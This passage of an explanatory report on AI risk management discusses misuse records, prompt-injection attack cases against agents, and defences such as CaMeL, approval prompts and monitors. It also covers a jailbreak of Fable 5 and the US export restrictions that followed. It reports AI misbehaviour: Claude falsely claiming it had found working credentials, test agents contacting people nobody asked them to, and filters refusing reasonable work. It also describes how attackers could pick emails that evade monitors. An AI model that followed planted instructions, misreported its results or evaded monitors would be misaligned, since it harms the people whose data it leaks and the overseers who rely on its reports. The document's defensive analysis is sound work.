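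Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's harmful abilities and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates. The work is valuable to a software team for its structure, which makes each assumption visible enough to correct.

Other researchers have applied similar ideas outside hacking. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Righetti that combines historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to estimate the probability and damage of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Bioterrorism has a much thinner historical record than ransomware.

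### Recorded misuse

Actual cases provide a check on such estimates. In November 2025, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group pretended to be a security firm doing defensive tests and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each attack. The group succeeded against a small number of its targets.

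This is direct evidence of automation, because a few people could pursue many targets at once. The report doesn't measure marginal harm, since it doesn't establish how many of those organisations the group would have breached without Claude. Claude also sometimes made the work harder by claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

Influence operations are harder to fit into the formula because success has no obvious monetary value. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned accounts behind two sets of campaigns. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough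 that officials denied them. Counting articles would make the Iranian campaign look substantial without showing whether it changed anyone's mind.

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI held North Korea responsible, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). According to a November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

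If Segal is right, the case is closer to the office assistant than to SaferAI's scenarios, in which the AI belongs to the attacker. A company that considers only how AI helps hackers could overlook a tool it installed itself. But attributing the whole $6.3 billion to that tool would be wrong, since attackers with months to prepare might have found another way in. If the tool raised their chance of success by one percentage point, its expected marginal harm was $63 million. No public evidence shows what the actual increase was.

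### What the records miss

Each of these cases is on record because somebody detected it. AI companies can observe misuse of their own services, but not of models that criminals download and run privately. Even the 12,000 attempts in Google DeepMind's study came partly from known groups using Google's own model, Gemini, so groups that nobody had identified are missing.

Murray and colleagues note that companies may hide an attack to protect their reputation, and attackers who publish anything usually mention only their successes. Calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many attacks failed. If a company knows of three frauds that worked and none that failed, the success rate could be 100% or well below 1%, depending on how many failed attempts went unnoticed.

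The company can roughly estimate how many attempts it misses by having its red team send employees harmless imitations of the bank-details fraud. If the team sends 20 and employees report five, the detection rate is about 25%, and the true number of attempts may be around four times the number reported. The true number could be higher, because a skilled fraudster's emails may be less noticeable than the red team's.

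Even a complete record may contain no rare losses. Suppose one successful fraud in every 1,000 costs $50 million and the rest cost $50,000 each. The rare case doubles the average damage, to about $100,000. A company with 12 successful frauds a year would have an 89% chance of seeing no such loss in ten years, and the average in its records would then be about half the true average.

Finally, the records describe older systems. The espionage group used a 2025 model, and SaferAI deliberately based its figures for harm without AI on data from before attackers widely adopted AI. If the company has had no fraud through the office assistant so far, that is some evidence about the old model, the old tools and the people who knew about them, but much weaker evidence about next year. By then the assistant may run on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fraudsters may have a better model too.

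## Deciding which question leads and which controls follow

A team rarely has time to finish both analyses before people start using its system, so it has to decide which question to ask first. The first analysis tends to determine which controls the team considers, and most controls make the system slower, more expensive or less useful.

### The case for starting with capability

A single inventory entry covers a harm no matter what triggers it, as with the three ways to lose the payroll file. An entry such as "can contact anyone on the internet" would also have covered AISI's test agents, which contacted real people though nobody had asked them to.

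An inventory of five tools is also easier to complete than a list of everything employees might ask for. The company controls the tools' permissions and can restrict `send_mail` in an afternoon, but it can't control whether fraudsters are interested in its invoices.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) gives another reason to care less about who started a harmful action. Ngo, drawing on research at OpenAI, expects the distinction between misuse and misalignment to lose much of its value as AI systems become agents. Once a misuser has given an agent a harmful goal and left it to work, the agent will behave much like one that adopted the goal by itself. The two cases differ only in "the very first bit". The defences overlap too. Software that monitors an agent for misaligned behaviour can also handle much of the monitoring of users, and finding a model that is waiting for a chance to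 pursue its own aims resembles finding one with a hidden backdoor.

For the office assistant, this is a good argument for checking files as they leave, because the check works the same way whoever wanted the file sent. It is a weaker argument for controls that act on the first step, because treating emails as untrusted but employees as trusted stops a thief who attacks by email but not one who is an employee. Ngo also thinks the right policy can depend heavily on the actor. Making AI models freely available might help terrorists build bioweapons, but if the main threat is a state that will have powerful AI anyway, free models might help defenders more. Ngo's argument therefore supports treating misuse and misalignment together, but not ignoring who is involved.

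The practical weakness of starting with capability is that it produces a long list of paths. ACaM found an average of about 45 per agent, and the method doesn't show which of them anyone would use.

### The case for starting with misuse

The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it. Sending a customer's contract to that customer is routine, while sending it to a competitor is a serious leak, yet the two `send_mail` calls differ only in the address. Security researchers write *proofs of concept*, short programs that show a software flaw is real. A company can use one to test a repair, and a criminal can use the same program as the start of an attack. An inventory entry such as "can write proofs of concept" doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

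Few of the possible harms are likely, so a team that works through an unranked inventory may spend its first month on paths that nobody would bother to exploit. Removing capabilities also makes the system less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. Users then find that the model refuses reasonable work.

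Defenders of the capability question can reply that likelihoods are very hard to estimate, as SaferAI's wide ranges show. Attackers also adapt, so closing the most likely route may make another more likely. And some capabilities, such as a `share_file` tool that nobody uses, are so easy to remove that doing so is worthwhile even if the danger is small.

### Testing both on the office assistant

Suppose the company cuts the assistant's tools to `read_file` and `send_mail`. This pair passes Willison's three-condition rule because the assistant never reads text from outsiders, though it can read private data and send it out. A dishonest employee can still ask it to email the customer contracts to a competitor.

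The rule misses this because it treats the user as trustworthy. Research on prompt injection often states this assumption. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), for example, has a threat model that lists users as trusted and outside sources of text as untrustworthy. If the user may be dishonest, the hostile instruction can arrive in the request itself, so the second condition is always met. Any set of tools that can read private data and send it out is then unsafe. On the original table of tools, this reduces the number of safe sets from 14 to 11. The three sets that become unsafe all combine `read_file` with `send_mail`, `share_file` or both.

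Now suppose the team starts with misuse and lists only employees, since only employees have accounts. It would find the employee who is leaving for a competitor and the one compiling a file on a colleague, and it might respond with access logs and a warning in the staff handbook. It would miss the fraudster with the false bank details, who has no account. To find the fraudster, the team has to look at the system's capabilities and notice that `search_mail` returns text written by strangers.

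Each analysis therefore relies on an answer to the other question. "Private data" means data that some people shouldn't see, and "outsiders" are people the company has decided not to trust. Whether the inventory is right that `read_file` returns nothing from outsiders depends on how staff use the file store. The misuse case about the supplier's price page, in turn, works only if the assistant can use `search_mail` and `fetch_page` in the same conversation. Whichever question comes first, the team should write down these assumptions and use the other question to check them.

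### Asking a person to approve

Removing or restricting a tool is the most dependable control, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Where employees need the tool, a common alternative is to ask the user before data leaves.

An approval prompt usually describes only the next action, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

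Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
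| The details, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but chance could explain the difference between the last two prompts. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people stop expecting them.

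Frequent prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending every action to a reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer, because each request uses some of the reviewer's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard fatigue from repeated requests as a core weakness of approval.

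Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts, but only if people use them to make decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who decided on each action individually.

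The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group approved more. For the office assistant, the results suggest that the company should set a few firm rules itself, such as "never send payroll data outside", and keep prompts for cases that need judgement. A prompt also won't stop an employee who wants to send the data outside, so that case needs a second person's approval.

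### Fixing the data flows in advance

Some designs settle where data may go before the model reads anything an outsider wrote. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a *privileged* model that sees the user's request and writes a plan but never sees the text that tools return, and a *quarantined* model that reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

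If an employee asks the office assistant to send the finance team a summary of a supplier's March quote, the plan might have three steps:

1. Find the quote with `search_mail`.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise it.
3. Send the summary to the finance team with `send_mail`.

Instructions hidden in the supplier's email could change the wording of the summary, but they couldn't add a fourth step or change the recipient, because the privileged model finished the plan without reading them.

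CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, because the plan comes from that employee's request. Its policies can protect against one. A policy that payroll data may go only to named people blocks the transfer no matter who asked for it, but someone at the company has to decide who those people are. CaMeL also doesn't stop the false bank details, because that fraud requires only a misleading summary.

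*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. Planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%.

The protection lowered the agents' success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore have a noticeably less useful agent in exchange for a benefit too small for this test to detect. The benefit may still be real, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have broken through every leading model in larger tests.

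Less strict designs let the agent do more but also let more attacks through. *CapLite* (2026) compared several designs on 15 small models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. Progent let through 676, but its agents completed 40.6% of their tasks while under attack. *CapLite*'s own design let through none, and its agents completed about 29%. It matched CaMeL's usefulness at less than a fifth of the cost.

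The results were much worse in *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted CaMeL and Progent for agents that work through a command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A command line is effectively one tool that can do almost anything, so it probably has fewer clear points for checking data than the office assistant's five tools do.

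Benchmarks may also make these designs look better than they are. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that current tests exaggerate both security and usefulness, and calls for longer tasks in changing environments. Some ordinary requests don't fit a fixed plan. If an employee types "do what Anna asks in her last email", the assistant can't plan the work before reading the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences can't handle such tasks.

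### Splitting one agent into two

The team could instead give `search_mail` and `read_file` to one agent, and `fetch_page`, `share_file` and `send_mail` to another. Each agent alone is safe under the three-condition rule. But if the first can send messages to the second, together they have all five tools.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted, as intended. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email to the outside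 address.

Their solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. With this change, no attack succeeded in their tests, and the success rate on professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Without such a barrier, the company gains little from splitting the assistant unless an employee reads what passes between the two agents.

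### Verifying users and monitoring

*User verification* means checking who someone is before giving them access. It is most useful for a public service, where a company can reserve risky functions for people it has vetted, as OpenAI does with its less restricted version of GPT-6.2. The office assistant's users already log in, but verifying their identity won't reveal that one of them has accepted a job with a competitor, though it will help the company trace any leak afterwards.

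Monitoring can detect harm as it happens or afterwards, but it prevents harm only if it can stop an action in time. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which data. It detected 89.2% of 120 actions that would have broken the user's restrictions. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little effect on harmless work. They wrote the test scenarios themselves, so a real company's results could be worse.

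Monitoring also means keeping records of what people do. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy does real harm to its relations with customers.

The table applies these controls to four ways the office assistant could cause a loss.

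| Control | An employee steals the payroll | A planted email steals it | The assistant attaches it by mistake | A summary confirms false bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool can send data outside the company | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| The employee approves outgoing data | No effect | Stops it if the employee notices | Stops it if the employee notices | No effect |
| CaMeL without data policies | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
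| CaMeL with a policy that payroll data stays inside | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Two agents that exchange ordinary text | No effect | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| User verification | Helps identify the thief | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A monitor that can block transfers | Stops it if the monitor recognises the data | Stops it if the monitor recognises the data | Stops it if the monitor recognises the data | No effect |

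None of the controls in the table stops the false bank details, because they all concern access or the movement of data. Preventing that fraud requires a different control, such as phoning the supplier on a known number. A team is much more likely to think of this if it has asked what a fraudster would want from the morning summary.

### Which question should lead

Which question should lead depends mainly on whether the team can list the system's uses and whether the harm lies in the action itself or in who benefits from it. The recommendations below are based on the arguments for each side, not on a trial comparing the two orders.

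| Kind of system | Start with | Reason | First controls to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow internal tool, such as a purchasing assistant | Misuse | The team knows the users and can list the uses | Remove tools that no listed use needs, and log outgoing data |
| Public chatbot without tools | Misuse | It can only produce text, so the harm depends on who wants the text and why | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
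| Agent with many services, such as the office assistant | Capability | Nobody can list the uses, and tools can be dangerous in combination | Restrict where data can go, fix data flows, and ask for approval in the remaining cases |
| General-purpose model | Capability | The developer can't foresee the uses or the tools that customers will add | Release in stages, verify users of risky functions, and monitor |

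In every row, the team asks the other question second. A team with a narrow tool should check for permissions left over from an earlier version. The office assistant's team should use misuse cases to rank its inventory, and a model developer should use threat profiles to work out which skills would add to existing dangers. A chatbot that gains web search can read outsiders' text and send data out, so it moves to the third row.

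Some changes make part of the analysis out of date.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A tool, its description or its permissions | The inventory and the combinations of tools |
| The model, its version or its safeguards | Red-team results, and any flaw the team ignored because the old model couldn't exploit it |
| Who can use the system or write text it reads | The list of misusers, and every entry that assumes only staff wrote something |
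| The data the system can reach | Who would want the new data, and which policies cover it |
| A connection to another agent | The two agents' tools as a single set |
| An attack or a near miss | Why each analysis missed it, if it did |

The company may not notice some of these changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that model suppliers can make updates that the customer does not control. A team should ask its supplier for a fixed version where possible, and otherwise repeat its tests on a schedule.

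### Claims of inability and claims of control

A company may have to convince a customer or regulator that it has done enough. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues adapt the format for AI. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* is the data that supports it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence is enough.

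A claim of *inability* is that the system can't cause the harm. The office assistant's team might claim that the assistant can't send payroll data outside the company, and support this with the code and permission settings of all five tools. That is strong evidence if the list of tools is complete. The team might also claim that the model isn't skilled enough to exploit the bug in `read_file`. A capability evaluation would be weaker evidence, and the claim could become false as soon as the team switches to a new model.

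To claim *control* is to claim that safeguards will prevent the harm even if the model can cause it. The evidence comes from attacking the safeguards. Suppose planted emails get the model to attempt a leak in 2% of trials, and a monitor misses 10% of attempted leaks. The combined failure rate is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, but only if the emails that trigger an attempt are no better than average at evading the monitor, and an attacker would look for emails that do both.

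A developer claiming control also has to specify which attackers its safeguards must withstand. An estimate based on emails from strangers doesn't apply to an employee who knows how the monitor works. A claim that the model is unable to cause the harm holds for any user, but becomes harder to make as models improve. After GPT-6 Astra's takeovers of Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model lacked the skill for a serious cyberattack, so its case for releasing the model has to rest largely on control.

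### The US restrictions of June 2026

The US government has faced a similar choice between the two questions. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the review lasts up to 30 days and focuses on advanced cyber capabilities, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

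A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Anthropic argued that it could control the risk from Fable 5 because safeguards would stop the public from using the underlying model's strong hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

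On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had never enforced such controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Supporters of the order considered the jailbreak a serious danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's response to the concerns had led to the controls. Some people outside the administration also wanted stronger powers over releases.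 A week before the restrictions, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) praised the executive order's framework but criticised the decision to make it voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessment found its risks unacceptable.

Critics replied that the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts made a similar point. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*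 reports that the signatories accepted that the Mythos-class models could find and exploit flaws, but said other models could too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work.

The government based its decision on what the model could do, without publicly naming a likely attacker or a specific prohibited use. It distinguished between users only by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. The order covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude people needed to fix the problem. The public evidence supports the critics on this jailbreak but doesn't settle whether Fable 5's safeguards would have withstood a more serious one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous skills.

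The government later relaxed the restrictions, partly by selecting which users could regain access. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Fortune (2026) describes as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

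Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria that draw on both questions. Two measure what an attacker gains: how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure how easily someone could find the jailbreak and turn it into an attack. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

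Whether the government now has a licensing system is still in dispute. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could treat such a request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic, though it accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime.

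The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the government publish the capabilities that trigger a review and the severity that justifies an emergency order. It also recommends requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any suspension, and having emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports renewal.
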